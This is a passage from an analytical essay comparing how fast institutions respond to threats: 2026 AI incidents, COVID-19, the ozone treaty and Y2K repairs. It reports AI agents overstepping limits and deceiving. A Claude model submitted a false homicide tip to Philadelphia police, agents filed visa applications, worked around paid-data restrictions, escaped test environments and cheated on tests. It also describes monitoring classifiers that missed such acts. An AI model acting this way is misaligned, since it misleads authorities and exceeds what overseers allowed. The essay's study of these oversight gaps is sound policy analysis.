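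The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their statement, the companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were increasing safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. Those steps overlap with the reported request to leave further work to a small coordinating team.

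In June Commerce had sent a legally binding order, and Anthropic obeyed it that night. The NSA reportedly made a request, and the companies seem to have followed the parts they found acceptable. They may also have been right not to stop. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have an obvious interest in that argument, but the events partly support it, since if two laboratories separately found weaknesses within a short period, a third probably could too.

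Outsiders can't tell how fast the response was, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery. The warning came reasonably soon if "recent months" means two, but if it means six, organisations lost time they could have used to begin replacing vulnerable systems, although officials may have used it to protect the most important ones first.

The warning has also had little effect so far. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. They have money, excellent engineers and detailed knowledge of the problem, and they still need months. A hospital or a town council will probably need longer, and it can't tell which of its systems to replace first because the companies haven't named the affected algorithms. The secrecy is defensible, since naming them would also help attackers.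 Even a completed switch can't protect encrypted messages that somebody has already copied.

Without the 2024 standards, governments would have had to warn everyone about a problem that had no good remedy. Preparation has shortened the slow stage, but that stage will still take far longer than the decision did.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

The third event did very little harm, which makes the delay easier to study. Late on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a page about a real killing, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area. The page had no description of the killer, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police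 a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes. Anthropic's instructions forbade the model to log in, buy things or submit "anything destructive", but did not forbid sending forms.

The department's system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor the police knew about it for ten weeks. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the fullest account of the dates, reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September and ended the test the same day. Anthropic told the police on 7 October and published a report on 9 October.

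The problem took 72 days to detect, even though Anthropic owned the model, the test and the logs, and needed nobody's permission to stop. No other institution in this section had more complete authority over its problem.

Anthropic was looking for incidents during most of that time. It had begun reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests, and reached this supposedly lower-risk test last. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, described a new classifier that blocks a model in real time when it tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. This test was supposed to have internet access, so a classifier like that had no obvious reason to trigger. On 9 September Anthropic reported that a search of about 481 million transcripts for incidents like its models' earlier break-ins had found no others of similar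 or worse severity. The false tip turned up 19 days later.

Anthropic considers the tip much less severe than a break-in, so there is no contradiction here. It had built its monitoring around the previous type of accident, but the next accident was of a different type.

The delay may also have allowed similar mistakes to continue. Novaknown, citing press reports, says that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, 19 of them in August. The government processed none of them. The applications may have come from a different test than the false tip did, but if somebody had found the tip in July, Anthropic might have checked its other tests for unwanted form submissions before August.

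The nine days between finding the tip and telling the police are harder to excuse. Anthropic said it notified them as soon as it finished its technical review. But it was certain enough to stop the test on the first day, and the police didn't need a full technical explanation to ignore a false lead. The department called the overall delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip along with other cases, such as working around restrictions on paid data, and concludes that their real-world impact was minimal. The tip had minimal impact because a spam filter in Philadelphia blocked it.

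Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This should prevent a repeat in those tests while it lasts. However, some of the reported incidents happened while staff were using Claude for ordinary work, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports the cut only for evaluations. The restriction also has a drawback, since a model never tested on the live internet may behave in ways its developer didn't expect when customers connect it.

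Outsiders learned of the tip only because Anthropic looked for it and then chose to publish. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argued after other incidents with AI agents that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". Arnold wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and a government response that is ready before the next one. Mandatory reporting could have shortened the nine days, but only better monitoring could have done much to shorten the 72.

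### The US-China channel for AI incidents

Some incidents will cross borders, and two governments that don't trust each other may mistake an accident for an attack. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.

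As of early December, there were no public reports of either government using the channel. They could have used it privately, and probably wouldn't have announced it. The cryptography findings would have been a natural subject because the weaknesses affect the internet everywhere. They were also among the hardest subjects to start with, since a useful warning about the weaknesses might have helped a rival's intelligence service find them.

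A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. Even when the other side answers, a channel can shorten only the time between one side learning of an incident and the other hearing about it. A perfect channel between Anthropic and the Philadelphia police would have saved at most nine days out of 81.

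## A warning that most governments were slow to act on: COVID-19

One company or government department could handle most of the AI incidents of 2026. But some safety plans depend on a visible early disaster, or a frightening near miss, to get governments to act together before anything worse happens. Anthropic's first scaling policy relied on this kind of hope.

COVID-19 tested the same hope under fairly good conditions. Pandemics were a familiar danger, and many governments had written plans for them. In 2003 another coronavirus, SARS, had reached 29 countries and territories and killed 774 people. Experts knew that a similar virus would be far more dangerous if people could pass it on before they felt ill. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which ran the main international inquiry, counted 16 reports since 2009 by high-level panels and commissions that recommended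 ways to prepare (*COVID-19*, 2021). Governments never carried out most of the recommendations. That is a much worse record than that of US agencies, which carried out 77% of GAO's recommendations, though those were mostly easier.

### The first ten weeks

The Panel compiled a detailed chronology, of which these are the main dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health authority alerts the city's hospitals to pneumonia cases of unknown origin |
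| 31 December | The World Health Organization (WHO) learns of the outbreak |
| 5 January 2020 | WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | The virus's genetic sequence becomes public |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm that the virus spreads between people |
| 23 January | Wuhan locks down |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency, with 98 known cases outside China |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 known cases in 114 countries |

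COVID-19 was detected quickly. Doctors in Wuhan noticed unusual cases, and WHO heard about them through three separate routes within a day of the city's alert.

WHO could have declared the emergency somewhat earlier. Its expert committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to declare one, although the Panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria by then. Governments had revised the International Health Regulations after SARS, and the new version set conditions that WHO's head had to meet before acting on an emergency. The Panel concluded that the regulations held back rapid action.

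But that delayed the declaration by about a week, and most governments then waited much longer. On 30 January the committee still thought countries could stop the virus if they found cases early, isolated them and traced their contacts. The declaration was the highest alert WHO could issue, since the regulations of the time didn't use the word "pandemic". Yet many governments let February 2020 pass, which the Panel called "a lost month", and took serious action only in March, once WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, cases were widespread or hospitals were filling up.

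It gave two reasons. Governments didn't fully appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and while the danger was uncertain, waiting seemed to have fewer downsides than acting. Waiting had also seemed to work before, because several outbreaks that alarmed experts after 2003 had faded without a global disaster. This time it did enormous harm. Known cases outside China rose from 98 to about 37,000 in the 41 days after the declaration, doubling roughly every five days, though some of that increase came from more testing.

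### The first American test kits

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, began developing a test in mid-January. In February it sent kits to public laboratories, and within days some of them couldn't get the kits to work properly. Until the laboratories could verify the kits, the CDC's own laboratory was the only one in the country able to test patients. A working version followed in late February. Connecticut Public (2021) reports, from an internal review that NPR sued to obtain, that the flawed kits delayed testing by weeks. KQED quotes a public laboratory official who recalled waiting another month. If cases double every five days, they grow nearly twentyfold during a three-week delay.

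*CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) examines what went wrong with the CDC's first test kits. The CDC had given the job of making them to its coronavirus research laboratory, which had two or three scientists and an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000, and wasn't set up for manufacturing. On 15 January the laboratory's lead scientist asked for about 20 more people, mainly from the influenza division, which knew how to make test kits. About 13 came, some of them part-time, while other units tried to keep their own teams together. The CDC then shipped kits before finishing quality control.

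The CDC had an emergency plan with a checklist of who was responsible for what, but neither the plan nor the agency's other guidance explained how to develop a test. The CDC told the auditors that it had produced these test kits faster than any before them.

### What the preparedness ranking predicted

In October 2019, weeks before the outbreak, researchers published the Global Health Security Index, which scored countries on how ready they were for a health emergency. The United States came first, but by June 2020 it was among the countries the virus had hit hardest, along with Britain, Sweden and Brazil. New Zealand and Vietnam had done better than their scores suggested. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* makes this comparison and points out that the index left out Taiwan, one of the best performers.

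Formal tests mostly supported this. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that neither scores on the index nor scores on the WHO-backed Joint External Evaluation were correlated with how fast countries detected and responded to the virus, or with deaths. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published studies concluded that the index had failed, and some found that countries with higher scores had more deaths.

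The result changed with time. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with death rates in the larger EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (−0.55). Early deaths probably depended on where travellers brought the virus first and how fast governments reacted, while good hospitals and vaccination programmes mattered more later. Richer countries also have older populations and tend to count deaths more completely.

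So the index probably measured something useful, but not whether leaders would act in February. The Panel thought such scores gave too little weight to political leadership, trust in government and the ability to adapt quickly. It recommended drills under realistic pressure. Counts of AI companies' safety frameworks have much the same weakness.

### Countries that acted early

Some governments did very well. The Panel studied 28 countries and found six that had tried to contain the virus aggressively: China, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. These governments found cases quickly, traced contacts, gave infected people somewhere to isolate, and mostly ran the response from one centre. Acting as a precaution gave them time to learn from other countries. Vietnam and Thailand show that a country didn't need to be wealthy to do this.

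Experience with earlier epidemics helped some governments respond to COVID-19. SARS had hit parts of east and south-east Asia hardest, and governments there had set up new agencies and clear lines of command. Countries that had fought Ebola also used what they had learned, although Ebola is a very different disease from COVID-19.

Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021) reports that Panel members held the whole pandemic to have been preventable, citing the low death tolls in countries that acted at once. Those death tolls are good evidence that a country could protect its own people for a year or more, but weaker evidence that the world could have stopped the virus, since that would have required nearly every government to succeed. The Panel also chose its 28 countries partly to include the best, worst and middling results. This is a sensible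 way to look for explanations, but it can't show how much of the difference in results came from acting early.

### Vaccines in eleven months

The vaccines are the best evidence that institutions can deliver something difficult very quickly. In April 2020, experts' optimistic forecast was that a vaccine was at least 12 to 18 months away. Britain authorised the first fully tested one on 2 December, less than eight months later and less than eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence became public. Few projects in any reference class beat their forecasts by that much.

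Much of the work behind COVID-19 vaccines was done before the pandemic. Researchers had spent decades on vaccines for HIV, Ebola and cancer, and they could apply those methods to the new virus. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, governments and donors had also set up the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) to fund vaccines against diseases that might cause epidemics. CEPI was sponsoring early COVID-19 candidates by 20 January 2020, when the world had fewer than 600 known cases and WHO was still ten days from declaring an emergency. CEPI didn't need every government to agree before it acted.

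Governments then removed most of the financial risk for companies. Normally a company waits for good trial results before it pays for large-scale production. In 2020 governments ordered doses in advance and helped pay for manufacturing while the trials were still running. This risked wasting doses of vaccines that failed, but it meant people could get a working vaccine almost immediately. By November 2020 the main US funding agency had spent $14 billion on vaccines, treatments and tests. The Panel cites an estimate that the pandemic would cost the world $10 trillion in lost output by the end of 2021, about 700 times as much. Regulators also used faster procedures for reviewing trials.

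Backing several candidates also made success more likely, though they weren't fully independent, because most of them targeted the same protein on the virus.

The vaccines were early by any past standard, but they still reached most of the world late. By official counts, about 1.5 million people had died before the first authorisation. By the spring of 2021, several rich countries had secured enough doses to cover their populations twice, while fewer than 1% of people in the poorest countries had received a single dose. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to buy two billion doses by the end of that year and had shipped 30 million by mid-March. The Panel thought that more money at the start would have helped COVAX secure supplies.

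AI safety has few close equivalents to a vaccine. A trial can show fairly clearly whether a vaccine works, but nobody yet knows how often an alignment audit misses a dangerous model. Vaccine makers also stood to profit from success, whereas a company that pauses AI development gives up revenue. The part of the vaccine effort that transfers best to AI is paying for several safeguards before anyone knows which will be needed.

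### The pandemic agreement

In May 2021 the Panel asked governments to adopt a pandemic convention within six months. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* records that they took until December 2021 just to set up a negotiating body, which held 13 formal rounds and finished its text in April 2025. WHO's member states adopted the agreement in May 2025, four years after the Panel's request.

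| Step | First target | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the agreement | May 2024 | Adopted on 20 May 2025, a year late |
| Adopt its annex on sharing pathogens | May 2026 | Moved to May 2027 |
| Open the agreement for signature | Once states adopt the annex | Not yet open |
| Bring it into force | 30 days after 60 countries ratify | Not yet possible |

Negotiators finished the agreement partly by leaving the hardest subject to an annex, to be settled later. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens, and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. The agreement can't open for signature without the annex, as WHO explains.

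Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes two competing models. The African countries' proposal would let each country or region keep control of its samples and raw data, and would require companies to accept legal obligations before using them. The EU would link existing laboratories and databases under common rules and give different users different kinds of access. More than 80 countries, mainly poorer ones, want standard contracts that companies can't escape. The EU and other rich countries worry that strict terms from the earliest stages would slow research and drive scientists to work outside the system.

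Both sides have a point. After 2021, poorer countries have good reason not to rely on generosity. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that Indonesia told the November talks, "No country wants its response to the next pandemics to depend on charity". But the dispute over sharing vaccines is now delaying the rest of the agreement, including its provisions on surveillance and supply chains.

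The urgency has also faded. In September 2026, one of the agreement's architects warned against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). That same month, some delegations agreed that there was no reason to rush (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Nine rounds of talks on the annex had produced no deal by mid-November, although the co-chairs reported considerable progress and planned three more rounds by March (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Governments again committed to finalizing the annex by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

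Even then, 60 countries will have to ratify. The only earlier treaty adopted under the same WHO power, on tobacco, took 21 months to come into force and needed just 40 ratifications. At that pace the pandemic agreement would apply from early 2029, nine years after the outbreak. The United States health secretary told the assembly that adopted the agreement, "we're not going to participate in that" (UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge to guard against future pandemics* (2025)). The agreement also gives WHO no power to impose measures such as lockdowns, so it couldn't force a hesitant government to act early in another pandemic.

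Governments managed a smaller reform sooner. In 2024 they amended the existing health regulations to add a higher alert level, called a "pandemic emergency", and the change took effect in September 2025.

Governments adopted new binding regulations just two years after SARS, although it killed far fewer people than COVID-19. They had been negotiating the regulations for about a decade, and the outbreak pushed them to finish. Emergencies also sped up work that people had started years before on the vaccines and on the post-quantum standards, which were ready when AI models found weaknesses in older cryptography. But negotiators had to start the pandemic agreement from nothing in the middle of the crisis, and most of the pressure had gone by the time they reached the difficult parts.

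### What AI researchers took from it

In the spring of 2020, AI safety researchers were already arguing about what the pandemic meant for a "slow takeoff", in which AI becomes powerful gradually. One common definition of a slow takeoff is that the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Many people thought this would be safer than a sudden jump, because society could learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a serious problem.

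The pessimists replied that COVID-19 had offered all three advantages and most institutions had wasted them. Governments had SARS to learn from and at least a month's warning from China, but people were still comparing the virus to flu in March. Unless institutions improved, the pessimists saw little reason to think a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes?* is a little more hopeful, arguing that gradual progress is more likely to go well overall, but that AI would also disrupt the world long before it became an existential danger.

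Critics of the comparison pointed out that the pandemic had brought new problems. Countries short of masks, for example, could no longer buy them from places the disease hadn't reached, as they could in earlier epidemics. The critics argued that the causes of misalignment, by contrast, should stay much the same as AI improves, so researchers can study them in weaker models. Others answered that governments had mainly failed at familiar tasks such as testing and timely lockdowns. The main critic conceded this, and the audit of the CDC's test kits supports it. The critics' point about AI has held up fairly well, since models have repeatedly cheated on tests or worked around restrictions over the years. However, newer models are better at recognising tests, so the same fault may be harder to find in them.

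Another reply was that most institutions had reacted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI if people had years to decide. Officials and companies have since made emergency decisions about AI within days. But in 2020 governments mostly used powers they already had, whereas a long, verified halt to AI development would need new laws and agreements. Congress still hasn't passed a law on frontier models, several months after AI agents first escaped from a test environment at OpenAI. Warnings about AI may also be less clear than rising case counts. For instance, Anthropic's biology tests could not establish a serious danger or rule one out.

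Some of the pessimists went further and called the pandemic a mass institutional failure, in which health agencies had obstructed testing and misled the public. One of them conceded that AI might go differently, because in the better scenarios the decisions would be made by technology companies full of specialists who understand the problem, and the companies' failures would look more like ordinary office politics.

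But health agencies have specialists too. The scientist who led the CDC's coronavirus laboratory had helped create a test for the 2009 flu that worked without trouble, according to KQED. In 2020 that scientist knew roughly how many people the job needed but couldn't get them. AI companies are probably better at moving staff, as Anthropic showed when it reassigned dozens of technical people during its November pause. Their main difficulty is competition. Anthropic's leaders understood the risks well, but they dropped the promise to pause because they expected less careful rivals to carry on.

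The argument that gradual progress gives more chances to learn has better support. Countries that had suffered from SARS responded better in 2020, and some observers thought governments also reacted faster to later variants of COVID-19. The AI incidents of 2026 led companies to pause some training and legislators to write stronger bills. Still, the countries that learned most from SARS were largely those it had hurt, although others had the same information for 17 years. People also tend to prepare for the last emergency. Early in 2020, many countries tested only people with symptoms who had recently been to Wuhan, so they missed other infections. Anthropic made a similar mistake when it built its monitoring around break-ins and overlooked a false tip to the police.

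The response to COVID-19 included New Zealand's success and a vaccine in eleven months, so "mass institutional failure" is too sweeping a description. But a government could protect its own people without waiting for the rest of the world, and CEPI could fund a vaccine without asking every government. One country can't protect itself in the same way from a dangerous AI system built in another, so a response to AI may depend more on joint action, which was the weakest part of the response to COVID-19. However, only a few companies can build the most advanced models, and most of them are in the United States or China. An AI warning would therefore have to persuade far fewer people than WHO's January 2020 warning did, but they would have more to lose by acting on it alone.

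## Two interventions that arrived: the ozone treaty and the year 2000 repairs

Governments have sometimes managed to act together, even though joint action was the weakest part of the response to COVID-19. In 1987 they agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the treaty worked, although most environmental treaties have had little of their intended effect. The year 2000 computer repairs needed less cooperation because companies and governments each fixed their own old software before an immovable deadline.

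### From a hypothesis to a treaty

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, could destroy it. Manufacturers used these cheap, non-toxic chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where they release chlorine that turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The chlorine survives the reaction, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

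American shoppers and companies reacted before the federal government did. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other brands followed. Congress passed a ban on CFCs in aerosols in 1977, and a few other countries, including Sweden and Canada, adopted their own. These bans were easy because pump sprays cost little. Even so, European governments refused to copy the American approach, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the US ban.

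Progress then stopped for several years, and in 1984 the ozone campaign would have counted as a weakened delivery at best. In 1980 the EPA proposed extending the limits to other uses, but new reports from the National Academy of Sciences put the likely ozone loss at 2–4%, well below earlier estimates, and the Reagan administration had little interest in more regulation. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped funding its research on alternatives. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the fall in aerosols.

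In 1985 British scientists discovered that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, leaving a hole where researchers had expected a slow decline. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the environmental group had also sued the US EPA for failing to act on CFCs and won a settlement that required a decision by 1986. This is a campaigner's account of its own victory, but it fits the pattern that US agencies take court deadlines more seriously than those set by Congress.

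Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before the evidence was complete. Scientists firmly attributed the ozone hole to CFCs only in March 1988. The treaty required richer countries to halve CFC production and consumption by 1998, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete ban and added more chemicals. Within a decade of the treaty, CFC production and consumption had fallen by more than 80%. By November 2026, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

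### How far the ozone layer has recovered

If current policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the official 2022 assessment, quoted in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* by WMO, the UN's weather agency. The full text of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year.

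The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusual weather and says recovery is still on track. A NASA scientist estimated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 peak. IFLScience's *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* reports that an MIT-led study also attributed the long-term recovery to the cuts in these chemicals, with high statistical confidence.

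An old exemption in the treaty now threatens to slow the ozone layer's recovery. The treaty doesn't limit chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that production would fall. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the typical leakage at 3.6% and found that production has been rising. If nothing changes, they expect these emissions to delay recovery over the middle latitudes, where most people live, by about seven years.

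The treaty came 13 years after the hypothesis, too late to prevent the hole but early enough to keep the damage from getting much worse. The ozone layer can heal once the chlorine declines, whereas a loss of control over AI might be permanent.

### Why the treaty worked

A few large chemical companies made most of the CFCs. In the mid-1970s DuPont alone had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity. Users were also concentrated in rich countries, so the treaty could take effect once 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. It took effect on 1 January 1989, less than 16 months after its adoption. The pandemic agreement, by comparison, needs 60 ratifications and isn't yet open for signature.

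The negotiators also gave countries a reason to join. Members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with non-members and threatened to ban imports of goods made with the chemicals. A country that stayed outside could keep producing CFCs, but it would lose many of its customers, and it would have trouble buying them if it didn't make its own. These measures largely removed the advantage of letting others bear the cost. Every country eventually ratified the treaty.

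Poorer countries received extra time and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. In November 2026 governments agreed on a budget of $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, although nearly half was left over from earlier years.

Perhaps the treaty's most useful feature for AI policy is that governments could tighten it without starting again. They can vote to speed up the schedule for a chemical already on the list, and the vote binds every member without new ratification. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which countries have to ratify. They added HFCs this way in 2016, because these substitutes spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all members have met their first HFC targets and that world production peaked in 2023.

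*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) explains why the modest first target mattered. Dugoua tracked patents and scientific articles on the 14 molecules that experts considered the best CFC substitutes, and compared them with industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Before 1987 there were few patents or articles on the substitutes, and the number wasn't growing. The treaty then raised patents by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A second method gave increases of only 135% and 180%, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but both methods show an increase. The first target made companies do research, the research made deeper cuts look cheaper, and governments could then agree to them.

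### How much the producers' interests explain

Cynics say DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol because it expected to make money, and there is a lot of truth in this. Maxwell and Briscoe show that the most common CFCs had earned poor profits since the 1970s, partly because the aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and fewer companies could make them. Customers would tolerate the price because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. A DuPont manager says in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that companies in this industry make money at the beginning and end of a product's life.

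But profits had been thin for about a decade before DuPont changed its position in September 1986. During that decade the ozone hole appeared, the company's own scientists concluded that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone, and strict American rules began to look inevitable. DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace campaign document, quotes a March 1988 letter to US senators, sent six months after the treaty, in which the company's chairman argued that the science did not yet justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, once scientists had tied CFCs to the hole, DuPont promised to stop making them.

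Dugoua found that patents on substitutes rose gradually after the treaty was signed. This is evidence against another version of the argument, that the industry already had substitutes and was keeping them secret, because companies should then have rushed to patent them immediately. Chemists had known the molecules on paper for decades, but companies still had to learn whether the molecules were toxic and how to use them in thousands of products.

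DuPont, the largest CFC producer, stopped fighting the rules and helped shape them because doing so served its interests, but the treaty was still necessary. Nobody would have paid five times as much for a substitute while ordinary CFCs were still on sale, so the profits DuPont hoped for depended on government action.

### The year 2000 repairs

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often saved scarce memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. In 1999 such a program would calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as 99 − 65, or 34. A year later it would calculate 00 − 65, or −65. The same error could affect benefits, interest payments and expiry dates. Some programs also failed to treat 2000 as a leap year.

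The American computer scientist Robert Bemer published a warning in 1971, but most organisations did little until the mid-1990s. The work was more tedious than difficult. Programmers had to find every date in old and often poorly documented code, change it, and test the result by setting the computer's clock forward. They could expand the year to four digits or, more cheaply, tell the program to read 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029, which only postponed the problem.

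The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion on the year 2000 problem between 1995 and 2001. Worldwide estimates ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion. The White House told federal agencies to have their most important systems ready by 31 March 1999. About 92% were ready by then, and nearly all of the rest by mid-December. Agencies usually do far worse, meeting only about half of their legal deadlines. The early target left nine months for late projects, and the final deadline was fixed, whereas Congress postponed the one for automatic train brakes. An organisation that didn't finish would also suffer most of the damage itself.

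Fear of lawsuits at first made the year 2000 problem harder to fix. A company that said its systems were ready might be sued if they failed, so many companies said as little as possible, and a bank couldn't easily find out whether its suppliers would still be working in January 2000. In August 1998 the Securities and Exchange Commission told public companies to report on their readiness, costs, risks and emergency plans. That October a new law protected companies that shared information in good faith, even if it turned out to be wrong. Another law, in July 1999, made most people wait up to 90 days for a repair before they could sue. Critics feared that it would reward companies that had neglected the problem, but it probably had little effect on the repairs because only five months were left.

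### Whether the repairs were needed

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs were the reason. The sceptics' best evidence is that Italy, Russia and South Korea started later and spent much less than the US or Britain, but also had few serious failures. Many small businesses and schools that had done almost nothing were fine too. The Australian economist John Quiggin concluded that much of the spending was wasted and that many organisations could have waited to see what broke.

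Engineers who worked on the repairs, such as Martyn Thomas in Britain, reply that they found and fixed many faults that would have caused real trouble. They had an interest in saying so, since consultants made a lot of money from the problem, but unrepaired programs did fail in tests when programmers set the clock forward. Countries that spent little also depended less on old custom-built systems, and they bought much of their software from international suppliers that had already fixed it. Comparing them with countries that spent more therefore can't show what would have happened if nobody had done the work.

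Some faults did get through. A program at a hospital in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff didn't notice the error until May 2000. Waiting to see what breaks doesn't work when nobody can see the failure, though it is reasonable for a shop's stock list.

The repairs to banks, benefit systems and other large old programs were probably necessary, and much of the later checking of small businesses and minor equipment probably was not, though nobody can say exactly which work was needed.

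### The conditions, checked against AI

| Condition | Ozone treaty | Year 2000 repairs | Advanced AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Yes | No, but each could fix its own systems | Yes, mostly in the US and China |
| A substitute or repair | Known on paper, developed after the treaty | Well understood | None proven for much more capable models |
| Agreed evidence | Strong but incomplete in 1987 | Anyone could reproduce the fault | Disputed |
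| A known date | No | Yes | No |
| Verifiability | Instruments detect the chemicals in the air | Programmers could set the clock forward | Depends mostly on access that companies grant |
| Low cost to the leading firms | Yes, with a chance of profit | No, but failure would have cost them more | No for a long pause |

We can't estimate a base rate from these two cases, because they were chosen for having succeeded. The conditions don't guarantee success either. Automatic train brakes had a limited number of railroads, a workable technology, a legal deadline and equipment that inspectors could check, and they were still five years late. The railroads had to pay for the brakes and gained little from them.

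The year 2000 repairs succeeded even though many organizations had to act, and the ozone treaty succeeded without a known date by which the problem had to be fixed, so neither a small number of actors nor a known date is essential. AI is weakest on the three conditions that both efforts met, which are a solution that engineers could expect to finish, a way to check progress, and leading companies that could bear the cost.

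Dugoua's results offer some hope about the first. Governments didn't need finished substitutes to act in 1987, and a binding rule on AI could push companies to invent better safeguards. But chemists already knew which molecules to work on, and nobody has a comparable list for aligning systems much smarter than people. Going from a 50% cut to a complete ban also took five years, longer than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6.

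The evidence on AI is less settled than the evidence on ozone was in 1987, and METR doubts that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The escapes of 2026 have alarmed legislators somewhat as the ozone hole did, but they don't show how dangerous the next models will be.

Checking compliance is a more serious problem. CFCs end up in the air, where scientists can measure them without asking the producer. Countries' reports of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas the treaty now covers, don't match the amount in the atmosphere, so governments know something is wrong with the reports. Even so, in November they couldn't agree on how to run new monitoring stations. An AI model leaves no such trace when it behaves badly inside a company, so outsiders may depend on the company to tell them, as they did with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. A law like the one of October 1998, which protected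 honest disclosures, might encourage companies to report more of these incidents, but they could still hide others.

The comparison with DuPont is weakest on cost. CFCs were a small and not very profitable part of a large chemical business, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI. A pause of several years could destroy either company if its competitors carried on. Any international limit on AI, including the agreement proposed in Plan A, would have to stop those competitors too.

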